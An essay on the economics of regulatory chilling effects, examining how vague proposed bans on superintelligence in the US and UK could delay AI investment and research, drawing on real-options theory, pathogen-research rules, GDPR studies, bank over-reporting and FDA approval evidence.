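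The British draft most resembles the case where developers know roughly where the legal line is, because taking the prescribed precautions reduces their legal risk but doesn't eliminate it. It should therefore lead to too much caution more often than too little. The American bill could affect developers of the most capable general-purpose models differently. If such a model can hack no matter what precautions its developers take, extra care barely reduces their legal risk, and they would have to either stop developing these models or accept the risk.

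### Why a profitable project waits

The prospect of a ban can also hold back investment, even if the ban would never punish anyone for what they did before it passed. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) explains why with a rule for investments that cannot be undone. Under this rule, an investor should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the expected regret, which is the probability that news will soon reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

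Suppose an investor can put 100 into an AI project. There is an 80% chance that the project will stay lawful and be worth 130, and a 20% chance that a ban will make it worthless. Investing today is worth

0.8 × 130 − 100 = 4

so the project is profitable. But suppose also that the legislature will settle the question in a year. An investor who waits will spend the 100 only if the answer is favorable, and so has an 80% chance of gaining 30. At 10% interest, that is worth

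0.8 × (130 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 21.8

in today's money. Waiting is more than five times as valuable as acting, and the investor delays a project that is worth doing now.

Bernanke's rule explains the difference. Waiting costs about 2.2, because the gain arrives a year later. Investing today carries a one-in-five chance of losing 100, which is an expected regret of 20. With the other figures unchanged, even a ban with about a 3% chance would make waiting a year the better choice.

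Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, reached the same conclusion using the example of a factory whose product's price would either rise or fall after a year. Building at once was worth $300, while waiting to see the price was worth $386. Pindyck concluded that governments trying to encourage investment may achieve more with stable and credible policies than with tax incentives or low interest rates.

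The argument depends on the investor being unable to recover the money. In the AI example, an investor who could get back 90 of the 100 after a ban would have no reason to wait. A company that buys chips can sell them or use them for other work, though perhaps at a loss, especially if many owners sell at once after a ban. A company that spends the same sum on training a model can't recover the computing time. Investors should be more willing to pay for equipment with several uses than for a training run that a ban might make worthless.

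They must also expect an answer fairly soon. If the chance of a ban were 5%, waiting two years to find out would barely be worthwhile, and waiting three would not. Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty that is unlikely to clear up soon does not delay investment. This is some reason to doubt that the 2026 bills have caused much waiting. Neither is likely to pass, and their defeat would not settle whether a ban is coming, since Casar has already suggested a narrower bill for the next Congress.

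Finally, the opportunity must still be available after the wait. In *Wait-and-See*, Stokey (2013) modeled firms facing a tax reform of unknown size and found that the best response always includes a period of delay. But she assumed that only one firm could take up each project. If rivals could take projects at once, competition to be first would rule out waiting. In the AI example, an investor would invest now only if the chance of losing the project to a rival during the year exceeded about 80%.

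The threat of an unclear ban could delay a medical software company that nobody wants to stop more than it delays the leading laboratories that the ban's sponsors have in mind. The laboratories are racing one another, so they have a strong reason to press on while the law is unsettled. A medical software company with a specialized product and no close competitor is freer to pause until the law is clear.

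### Delay and permanent loss

In Stokey's model, firms that put off investment until they know a new tax rate build up a stock of projects and cash. They invest in a burst when the government announces the rate, and the burst is larger if the rate is lower. If AI investors behave the same way, a fall in investment while a bill is pending would overstate the lasting damage, because some of the money would return once the law was clear.

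In the example, a one-year delay reduces the project's expected value from 24 to 21.8, a loss of about 9%. If the investor permanently abandons a project that would have been lawful, all of its value is lost. These figures cover only the investor's losses. If the product is a treatment, a patient who needed it during that year doesn't benefit from the boom that follows.

Some opportunities are also lost by waiting. A start-up may run out of money before the legislature decides. A doctoral student who must choose a thesis topic this autumn may spend the next ten years on something else. Stokey assumed that stored projects do not deteriorate, which is more realistic for a vacant building plot than for a research team whose members have other offers.

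If investors have no prospect of learning whether a project will be banned, they can only fund it now or never. With the same payoffs, they fund it if the chance of a ban is below about 23% and abandon it if the chance is higher. So a distant or indefinite decision affects projects with a modest legal risk less than a decision due next year does, but it can permanently end those with a high legal risk.

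Once a vague ban is law, expected penalties become the deterrent, and they have no natural end date. The $10 million project stays on hold until a court or regulator makes punishment unlikely enough, which could take a long time. According to *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, defendants in the United States can challenge any criminal law as too vague, but courts have very rarely struck down an otherwise valid law because it might deter lawful conduct other than speech. Even in speech cases, the Supreme Court has no settled test. It has allowed a group to sue before any prosecution because there was a credible threat of one, but in other cases it has dismissed fear of surveillance as merely subjective.

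Without a successful early challenge, the law may become clear only after prosecutors bring someone to trial. Every developer would benefit from the ruling, but none would want to be the defendant. If developers are too afraid to work anywhere near the ban's limits, few cases will test those limits and they will stay unclear. Official guidance could clarify them without a trial.

### What would weaken the effect

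Rare enforcement would help the $10 million project. If prosecutors acted in only one case in ten, the chance of punishment would fall from 2% to 0.2% and the expected loss from $20 million to $2 million, so the company would go ahead. Smaller penalties work in the same way. However, both changes would also weaken deterrence of the people legislators want to stop, those deliberately trying to build superintelligence, by reducing their expected penalty. The number of prosecutions may also be a poor guide to fear, because Penney expects personal threats to chill more than general ones. For example, a warning letter to one named laboratory could have a stronger chilling effect than a statute addressed to the whole industry.

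An intent requirement better separates the two groups because it protects people who cross an unclear line by accident. American courts already use them to give speakers "breathing space". In *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect*, Kendrick accepts that the fear of chilling speech is legitimate but doubts that anyone can measure how well this remedy works, since that requires predicting what people would have said under a different rule. Anyone trying to work out how much research an intent requirement had saved would face the same difficulty.

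The legal risk also depends on what prosecutors must prove about intent. Requiring them to prove that the accused intended to build superintelligence would remove most of the risk for the makers of a coding assistant, but both bills also punish recklessness.

Companies are best protected from the chilling effect when their work is far from superintelligence. If a scheduling company has a one-in-100,000 chance of being held in violation, a $1 billion penalty has an expected cost of only $10,000. No sensible company would abandon a $10 million product over that. A ban that covers only superintelligence should therefore not deter most ordinary software work, even if the definition is unclear in borderline cases.

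The lists of precursors reduce that distance for anyone working on autonomous research, hacking or chemistry. If the lists clearly cover a project, as they do the university group's overnight experiments, its members would stop because the work was illegal rather than because they feared a mistake.

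## Why universities and firms restrict more than the law requires

Universities and large companies tend to separate the person who wants a project from the people who decide whether it is worth the legal risk. In the examples so far, the same person usually did both. At a university or large company, a professor proposes an experiment, a compliance office decides whether the rules allow it, and the institution's lawyers advise the office. All of them can act sensibly and the institution can still over-comply, meaning it forbids or delays more than the law requires.

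### How a question turns into a refusal

In the earlier example of the university group whose agent runs machine-learning experiments overnight, the professor believes that her staff approve enough of the design to keep the agent short of "material autonomy", the test in the British draft. She asks the compliance office to confirm it. Like any developer, the compliance officer weighs the project's value against the chance and size of a penalty, but the officer would receive almost none of the benefit. The professor would get the credit for a discovery, but if the experiment led to a conviction, investigators would want to know who approved it, so even a very small risk gives the officer enough reason to refuse.

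When a university officer asks counsel whether a professor's project is lawful, counsel has reason to advise waiting for guidance. That advice rarely embarrasses anyone, while a lawyer who writes "probably lawful" may have to defend the phrase years later. The advice would also have legal consequences under ControlAI's draft, because clause 8 requires a court judging recklessness to consider any failure to act on warnings. Once counsel has put a concern in writing, the professor can't safely ignore it, even if it was unfounded.

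The office may never refuse a project. It can ask for a risk assessment, and then a second one, until the student who planned to do the work has picked another subject. The next professor hears about this and doesn't ask. A count of refusals would therefore miss much of the lost research.

Universities need grants and good professors, so a research director who keeps losing both will press the compliance office to approve more projects. But the institution can also have reasons to be just as cautious as that office. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order on dangerous pathogen experiments, requires every federal life-science grant to include a term under which one scientist's violation may count as the employer's. The institution can then lose its current funding and up to five years of new life-science grants. Suppose a university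 receives $200 million a year in such grants, and a doubtful project would bring in $1 million. Five years of exclusion would cost $1 billion, so the university should turn the project down if it sees more than a one in a thousand chance of being excluded for that long, however good the science is.

### Outsiders with a veto

A project that passes the university's review still needs money, computers and eventually a publisher. The American bill forbids funding a covered system, so a foundation would want its own legal opinion. The British draft applies to people who "materially influence" work in the United Kingdom, and clause 38 lets a court consider funding and approval decisions. A program officer in New York who approves a grant to a London laboratory might therefore be covered.

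Insurers can exclude risks they cannot price. An hour of legal review may cost a cloud provider more than a small academic account is worth, and the provider can write terms of service that forbid more than any statute does. Journals can also delay publication. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. The board later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012, several months late.

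Each additional approval a project needs lowers its chance of going ahead. If a project needs five approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each, it has only a 59% chance of getting them all, assuming the decisions are independent. In practice they are unlikely to be independent. The approvers may all rely on similar legal advice, and then a single overcautious opinion can stop many projects at once.

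### The price of the pathogen laws

The best-known measurements come from dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress used the USA PATRIOT Act and a 2002 bioterrorism act to tighten control over who could handle about 60 listed pathogens and toxins. *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, in Popular Science, reported that prominent bioscientists were frightened and that a graduate student in Connecticut faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed.

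In 2010 M. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published a study in *PNAS* of what happened next. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and used a pathogen outside the rules as a control. By their estimate, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act*, the cost of research on the listed pathogens rose two- to fivefold. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules, gives the figures behind this estimate:

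| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| Unregulated control | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The control matters because papers were becoming more expensive even where the laws did not apply. Dividing by the control's increase leaves a rise in cost per paper of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. The laws can't explain all of that rise either, because funding for defense against bioterrorism grew sharply after 2001, and new laboratories spend a lot of it before they publish anything.

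Dias and colleagues found that the total number of papers rose, and Discover's *Study* noted that the laws did not appear to deter newcomers. The rules made research much more expensive but did not drive scientists out of the field. Some of the added expense probably came from over-compliance, since *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes government agencies adding stricter security programs of their own on top of the regulations. But the number of papers per dollar doesn't show how much of the expense came from obeying the law and how much from exceeding it.

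The study also provides little evidence about vagueness, because a laboratory could look up whether its pathogen was on the list. The figures are better evidence of how a fairly clear rule with criminal penalties can burden the people it covers while leaving others mostly unaffected.

### Gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2026

Later US rules on pathogens relied less on lists. Gain-of-function experiments alter a pathogen so that it causes worse disease or spreads more easily, often to learn how it might evolve naturally. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work on influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the two bird flu studies, told Greenfieldboyce (2014) of NPR in an email that he would start no new projects and would consult the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, about his current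 ones. Taken literally, his promise went further than the pause, though he may just have worded it loosely.

NIH initially stopped 21 projects and later released about half of them. Some of the released work aimed to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test drugs and vaccines. A virus that newly infects mice has, in a sense, gained a function, but this was not the kind of research that had frightened the public. NIH could correct such mistakes by granting exceptions. It lifted the pause in December 2017.

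The 2025 order left less room for correction. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that "could result in significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment or altering the range of hosts it infects. Trump signed the order on 5 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities had been preparing for a different policy that was due to take effect the next day.

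According to an NIH memo, the agency told its own scientists to look for *potentially* dangerous work and find safe ways to halt it, although the White House had not yet issued its guidance on suspensions. The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* web page described the order as pausing research that "could or will" make a pathogen more dangerous. The order itself covers projects that seek or achieve one of its listed outcomes, so a scientist who relied on the university's summary might well have stopped more work than the order required. On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave every grantee until the end of the month to search its projects for covered work. NIH would not accept requests for exceptions.

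The clearest example of a rule widening at each step comes from NIH. The director's office asked the institute for infectious diseases to list projects that "could potentially" meet the definition. Staff there, who were best able to tell dangerous work from harmless work, listed the projects and then removed those that, in their judgment, did not meet it. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, treated the removals as a failure to comply and ordered staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces the agency's account, which calls the staff's assessment inappropriate.

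NIH suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy group that wants the money restored. Most of these used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system, and some were meant to weaken the bacterium. The group cites a Washington Post report that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had judged safe. He flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The order had called for the government to "clearly define the scope of covered research", but his reading made the scope less clear. That weakens the argument that he wasn't over-complying because the administration that wrote the order may have wanted it read broadly.

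The replacement policy was due within 120 days but is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Even then, the roughly 40 projects stayed suspended, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. In it, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of such research, worries that the new policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious diseases. The policy does not ban the development of medical countermeasures, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes, but that helps little if nobody can distinguish basic research on a disease from work on a countermeasure.

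The new federal policy on high-risk life science research replaces a limited list of pathogens with a test based on the potential consequences of research, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). Institutions therefore have to screen all their life-science research, including work that nobody thinks is risky, according to Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*. Scientists must also state in writing whether a proposal qualifies as dangerous. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that a false statement can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal funding. Flagging a harmless project only takes time, so it is safer for scientists to flag it.

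The American bill describes precursor traits as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. A ban on AI with such traits would put computer science departments in much the same position. They would also have no list to check, and would have to judge what a line of research might eventually make possible.

### Lax institutions and sensible caution

Some institutions are too lax. In testimony to a US Senate committee, the law professor Greenberger listed reported violations at high-security laboratories, including incidents with *Brucella* at Texas A&M and *Shigella* at the University of Texas at Austin. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group hostile to such research, reports that NIH managers flagged experiments during the 2014 pause that would test whether newly built coronaviruses could infect animals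 and human cells. An agency committee let them go ahead. Critics of that decision would say that NIH worried too little about breaking its own rule.

Legislators also intend some of the delay. If a review holds up a hundred harmless projects for a month and catches one that could have started a pandemic, most people would consider the delay worthwhile. The tuberculosis suspensions are harder to defend because reviewers had already cleared the work, so continuing the pause produced no further information. Delays under an AI ban would need to be checked for the same problem, since waiting a month for an answer is very different from waiting indefinitely after experts have approved the work.

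Regulators can also require less where the danger is low. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its biosafety rules to all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026). Universities might not relax their own procedures in response, because the officer who drops a check still gets no credit for the time it saves.

### Foreign students and export controls

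Export controls can also limit who may take part in research. Under US law, showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen in an American laboratory can count as exporting it to that person's country. Research intended for open publication is mostly exempt, but the exemption becomes doubtful when, for example, a company sponsor wants to approve papers before they appear or the work uses someone else's restricted data.

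Suppose a Chinese doctoral student wants to join a project whose status is unclear. The university can analyze the contract, apply for a license and wait, or give the place to an American. The first two options take time and leave the university exposed if it gets the analysis wrong. Choosing an American spares the export control office the delay and the risk, and the student may never learn the reason. In 2009 John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence after he let a Chinese and an Iranian student work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project. His violation was real, but a compliance officer elsewhere could easily respond to the case by restricting more than the law requires.

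Discrimination law gives universities a reason not to over-restrict, since a university that excludes people by nationality without a legal reason can face a lawsuit. It is difficult to measure how far this fear offsets the fear of breaking the restrictions, because universities have no record of the students they never invited. Restrictions on pathogen research had a similar effect on collaboration, and CMU Portugal's account of the Carnegie Mellon study mentions new limits on work with foreign partners. Keith, a university lawyer writing after the 2001 attacks, complained that some of the new laws and policies replaced the university's judgment on core academic matters with that of law enforcement.

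AI laboratories recruit doctoral students from around the world. The reported offenses in both bills do not depend on nationality, but a university that considered a method a step toward superintelligence might start asking which students should see it.

### Banks that report too much

Institutions can also over-comply by reporting too much. Clause 12 of ControlAI's draft requires anyone who supplies computing power to tell the Home Secretary if they know or suspect that a customer is using it in connection with an offense. Suppliers face a civil penalty for failing to report without a reasonable excuse, but not for an honest report that turns out to be groundless.

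Banks have worked under similar incentives for decades, and Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled the result. A bank sees signs that a transfer may be money laundering but never knows for sure. It pays a fine only if investigators later prove laundering that it did not report. Even when a transfer looks innocent, the bank will report it if

*q* × *d* × *F* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that an innocent-looking transfer is in fact laundering, *d* is the chance that investigators discover it without a report, *F* is the fine, and *c* is the cost of writing the report. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything.

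Excessive reporting makes offenders harder to catch. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 AI customers, of whom ten are breaking the law, and its checks correctly classify 90% of each group. If it reports only the suspicious ones, the authorities receive 1,008 names, nine of them offenders. With time to investigate 500 names a year, they catch four or five offenders. If the provider reports every customer, the same effort catches one offender every two years. Takáts showed that reporting everyone gives the government the same information as reporting no one, so as the fine for failing to report increases, prosecutions first rise and then fall.

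The American record loosely fits this pattern. Reports by banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, but money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency that collects the reports complained that banks were filing them regardless of how suspicious the transaction was. One bank reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. But the agency didn't levy its first fines for missing reports until 2002, three years after the peak, so if fines started the decline, they were other fines. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

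In Italy, however, inspections led banks to file more suspicious transaction reports, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections with banks that had none. More pressure can therefore produce better information, at least up to a point. In the Netherlands, where supervisors dealt with banks more cooperatively, the number of reports fell and their quality improved.

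A supplier of computing power would probably start over-reporting at a lower penalty than a bank would. In Takáts's model, less reliable signs of wrongdoing lower the fine at which people report everything, and a cloud provider often can't see what its customers are computing. Suppose a report costs £200 to write and the authorities would discover one in ten offenders without it. For a customer with a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking the law, such as a group running autonomous experiments, reporting saves the supplier money on average once the penalty exceeds £2 million. For a retailer with a one-in-100,000 chance, the penalty would have to exceed £200 million. The draft doesn't set an amount, but a penalty between those figures would lead suppliers to report many innocent researchers to the Home Office and not report the retailers.

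Reporting a customer may not be enough to protect a manager. Someone who has reported a suspicion could hardly use the draft's defense for people who unknowingly contribute to another person's offense. The draft also promises reduced liability to people who inform on others, but it leaves the terms to later regulations. The safest course may therefore be to report the customer and close the account.

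Takáts recommended lower fines, a fee for each report, and a period without fines for banks with a good record. He also found that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because investigators then search harder and banks already have more to fear. Ministers who regard superintelligence as a threat to the state would be tempted to raise it instead. ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to publish guidance on what should make a supplier suspicious, which could spare many innocent customers. But the draft sets no deadline, so suppliers might have to start reporting before the guidance appears.

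## Evidence on investment and product development

If the models of deterrence are right, an unclear ban should lead investors to postpone irreversible projects and small firms to give up experiments. Economists have looked for both reactions in company accounts, venture capital deals and app stores. The rules they studied were much milder than a ban on superintelligence, and most brought new costs and new uncertainty at the same time. This matters because better drafting of a ban can reduce uncertainty but not the cost of obeying a rule that everyone understands.

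### Uncertainty about policy in general

Uncertainty can't be observed directly, so *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) estimates it by counting articles in ten leading US newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". Trained students read 12,000 articles to check the method, and the index built from their judgments closely matched the automatic one.

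The economists then compared US listed firms from 1985 to 2012 by how much their industries sell to the federal government. If policy uncertainty makes firms cut back, a missile maker should cut back more than a shoe maker in the same quarter. The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the government, a rise of that size went with a one-time drop of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%. Hiring also slowed. Sales did not clearly fall, which is some evidence that these firms were holding back rather than just losing customers.

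Baker and colleagues call their results "not necessarily causal". Uncertainty about whether Congress will order a company's missiles also differs from uncertainty about whether an AI product will be legal. Finance is a better parallel, since financial firms sell almost nothing to the government but face heavy regulation. Their investment fell only modestly when newspapers wrote more about uncertain financial regulation. Health-care firms reacted more strongly to uncertainty about health policy.

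If firms delay because they cannot get their money back, uncertainty should reduce irreversible investment most. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) found that pattern using a version of the same index. The study covered 10,278 US firms from 1987 to 2013, according to *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* (Szudejko, 2016). Gulen and Ion estimated that investment rates fall by an average of about 8.7% when the index doubles. The effect grows for four or five quarters, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). Firms then invest more to meet pent-up demand once the uncertainty clears, as Stokey's model predicts, but the rebound takes two to three years.

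The weakness of all this work is that a newspaper index of uncertainty rises in bad times, when firms invest less anyway. Gulen and Ion attribute almost a third of the 32% fall in investment during the financial crisis to policy uncertainty, but that share is hard to separate from the effects of the banking collapse.

Elections for governor avoid much of this problem because their dates don't depend on the economy. *Candace Jens*, a profile in Tulane University's Freeman Magazine, describes Jens's study of about 8,200 US firms between 1984 and 2008. The firms cut capital spending by an average of 5% before an election in their home state, and by as much as 15% before a close one. Managers know when uncertainty over an election will end, but a campaign for a superintelligence ban that moves from one Congress to the next has no set end date.

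Company size may matter as well. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment* reports no apparent effect of policy uncertainty on investment by the largest 20% or so of listed firms. If AI companies behave the same way, the leading laboratories would have a second reason, besides the race between them, to continue their work under the threat of a ban. But a superintelligence ban would single out the largest firms, unlike general uncertainty about taxes or spending.

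### Venture capital after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison. It limits what companies may do with personal data, and national regulators have wide discretion in applying it. Fines can reach 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is more. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018.

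*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared technology deals in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world from 2014 to 2019. After enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%. The drop was larger in the first six months than afterward, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the study's publisher, INFORMS. It was also larger, at about 31%, for ventures that rely heavily on data.

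The United States is an imperfect comparison group because money that leaves Europe may go there. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and ten European deals move to the United States. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but it now has 18% fewer than the United States. Jia and colleagues found a similarly large drop when they compared Europe with the rest of the world instead, so money moving to the United States can't be the whole explanation.

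The timing of the effects suggests that the cost of the law mattered more than uncertainty about how it would be applied. From April 2016 to May 2018, investors could know that the law was coming but not how regulators would apply it, so they had reason to wait. Yet *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reports much smaller effects in those two years than after enforcement began. This evidence is not conclusive, because many investors may have ignored the law until it was close, and authorities in different countries could still disagree after that about what counted as compliance.

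The behavior of foreign investors is better evidence that uncertainty caused some of the damage. The table shows the declines in investment that Jia and colleagues found after enforcement began, again relative to the United States.

| Home of the investor | Fall in number of deals | Fall in amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |
| Another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| Same country as the venture | 12.1% | 28.1% |

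US investors pulled back from European start-ups more than European investors did. Compliance costs alone don't explain the difference, because a start-up has to meet the same requirements whoever funds it. US investors may have pulled back further because they knew less about how local authorities would behave. Jia and colleagues also suggest that European investors had fewer good alternatives. In a later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that US investors also became less likely to lead a European funding round or to fund one alone, the roles in which an investor has to judge the legal risk itself.

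A British superintelligence ban might therefore cost British start-ups more of their American funding than of their British funding, and founders who need a foreign lead investor would be affected first. The size of the effect is much harder to infer from GDPR. GDPR applied to almost any company with European customers, but a company that met its requirements could keep operating, and the penalty it threatened was a fine on the company, not prison for its founders. A superintelligence ban would apply to far fewer companies, but the American bill's precursor clause, as Reason and Roll Call describe it, leaves a covered system with no obvious way to comply except by removing the trait. The GDPR figures therefore probably understate the effect on a start-up that builds autonomous research agents and overstate it for one that sells scheduling software.

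### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined product development by tracking 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%.

The disappearance of old apps did little harm to users, since those apps together averaged only 3.3% of the market. The loss of apps that were never launched did much more. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of total use going to each new cohort of apps fell by 45.3%, nearly as much as the number of launches, and that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%. If developers could tell in advance which apps would fail, a law that halved launches would have prevented mostly failures,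 and use of new apps would have fallen only slightly. Developers evidently could not predict their successes very well. The same is probably true of small AI projects, so a ban could deter valuable projects as well as those that would have failed.

A University of Oxford (2022) critique attributes most of the app disappearances to Google rather than GDPR. In 2018 Google began removing outdated apps for the first time in its store's ten-year history. The number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in March and by another half million before the end of April. GDPR enforcement did not begin until 25 May, and thousands of developers are unlikely to have withdrawn their apps because of it on the same day. Apple had always removed old apps and had no comparable purge, and the number of apps in its store barely changed when the law took effect.

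Janßen and colleagues looked for a part of the world unaffected by GDPR and didn't find one. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, while the share in six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7% to 50%. They concluded that the law had effects far beyond Europe. A purge by Google would explain the figures at least as well, because Google would have removed outdated apps wherever their developers were based. Apps that requested sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that requested none, which counts against this explanation, but Google was also cracking down on apps with poor privacy practices.

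The fall in new apps is better evidence. Launches in Apple's store had also halved by late 2018, which a cleanup at Google cannot explain. University of Oxford researchers suggest that changes to Google's review and search methods discouraged new apps, but those changes didn't apply to Apple either. Launches began to fall on both platforms before GDPR was enforced, as one would expect if developers anticipated it. A maturing app market could also have caused some of the decline, and without a comparison group unaffected by GDPR, nobody can say how much. Janßen and colleagues estimate a long-run loss of 32% in the benefit consumers get from apps. They assume GDPR caused the whole drop in launches, so their figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

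They also surveyed 650 app developers in Germany in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app and decided not to launch it. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so the true rates may be higher.

Asked what made compliance difficult, 85% of the developers named administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the details of the law. Some of those who lacked knowledge might have found a clear answer by paying a lawyer, so the 36% doesn't measure how many faced a vague law. But one developer had removed several small apps "to minimize the risk" and blamed an uncertain and opaque legal situation. This is a clear example of the chilling effect, and it affected small products first, as one would expect with a fixed penalty. The survey suggests that the effect did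 occur but was less common than administrative burdens.

### Medical devices, where guidelines made a difference

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek approval for a new type of device with the companies that followed it. All faced the same agency and the same law, but the pioneer applied before the agency had settled how to judge such a device. The pioneer spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval. By Stern's rough calculation, a delay of that length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

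Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was and much more to do with whether the FDA had published guidelines on how to evaluate the device. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the agency issued guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Of all these studies, Stern's comes closest to separating uncertainty from the burden of the rule, because the devices still needed approval and the main change was that everyone knew what the agency wanted.

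This evidence calls for caution because the FDA may publish guidelines when it has come to understand a device, and that understanding could itself speed up approval. Stern's data also cover only devices that companies submitted, not those they never tried to develop. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* also reported. This is consistent with small firms being unable to afford the delay, but large firms may also invent more devices.

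The parallel in AI is the approval scheme in S. 5493, under which companies would submit plans to a new department before developing advanced AI. The first company to apply would face officials who had never judged such a request. Published criteria might shorten its wait by months. They would not help with the precursor ban, where the difficulty for many companies is that their work may be prohibited.

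Clear rules can also deter work. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases where the FDA relaxed the rules for some established types of medical device but not others. Because these products were familiar, legal uncertainty should have had little effect. New technologies still increased in number and improved in quality in the deregulated groups, and more firms entered. The largest increases came from small firms with little experience of regulation.

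The economists Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found something similar in France, where many labor regulations begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. Although the threshold is clear, companies just below it were less likely to innovate than their size would suggest, and they responded less to new demand, apparently because growth would take them over the line. The American bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could have a similar effect on AI. A laboratory would know exactly where it stood, but it might still train a weaker model than it wanted in order to stay below the limit.

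Avoiding a threshold isn't always a loss. If models just above 10<sup>25</sup> operations are dangerous, the law is meant to make developers stop short of that level. The French companies, however, gave up innovations that the labor regulations had no reason to discourage.

### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority briefly blocked ChatGPT, a general-purpose AI system, over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after the block.

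The study's summary reports a fall of around 50% in Italian output. That figure refers only to the chance that a programmer publishes a finished version of some software on a given day, which was about 2.4% in the sample. For programmers who listed a company or other organization on their profile, that chance roughly halved on the first two business days after the block, but the difference was gone by the third. Their total activity on the site didn't change, and programmers without an affiliation showed no effect.

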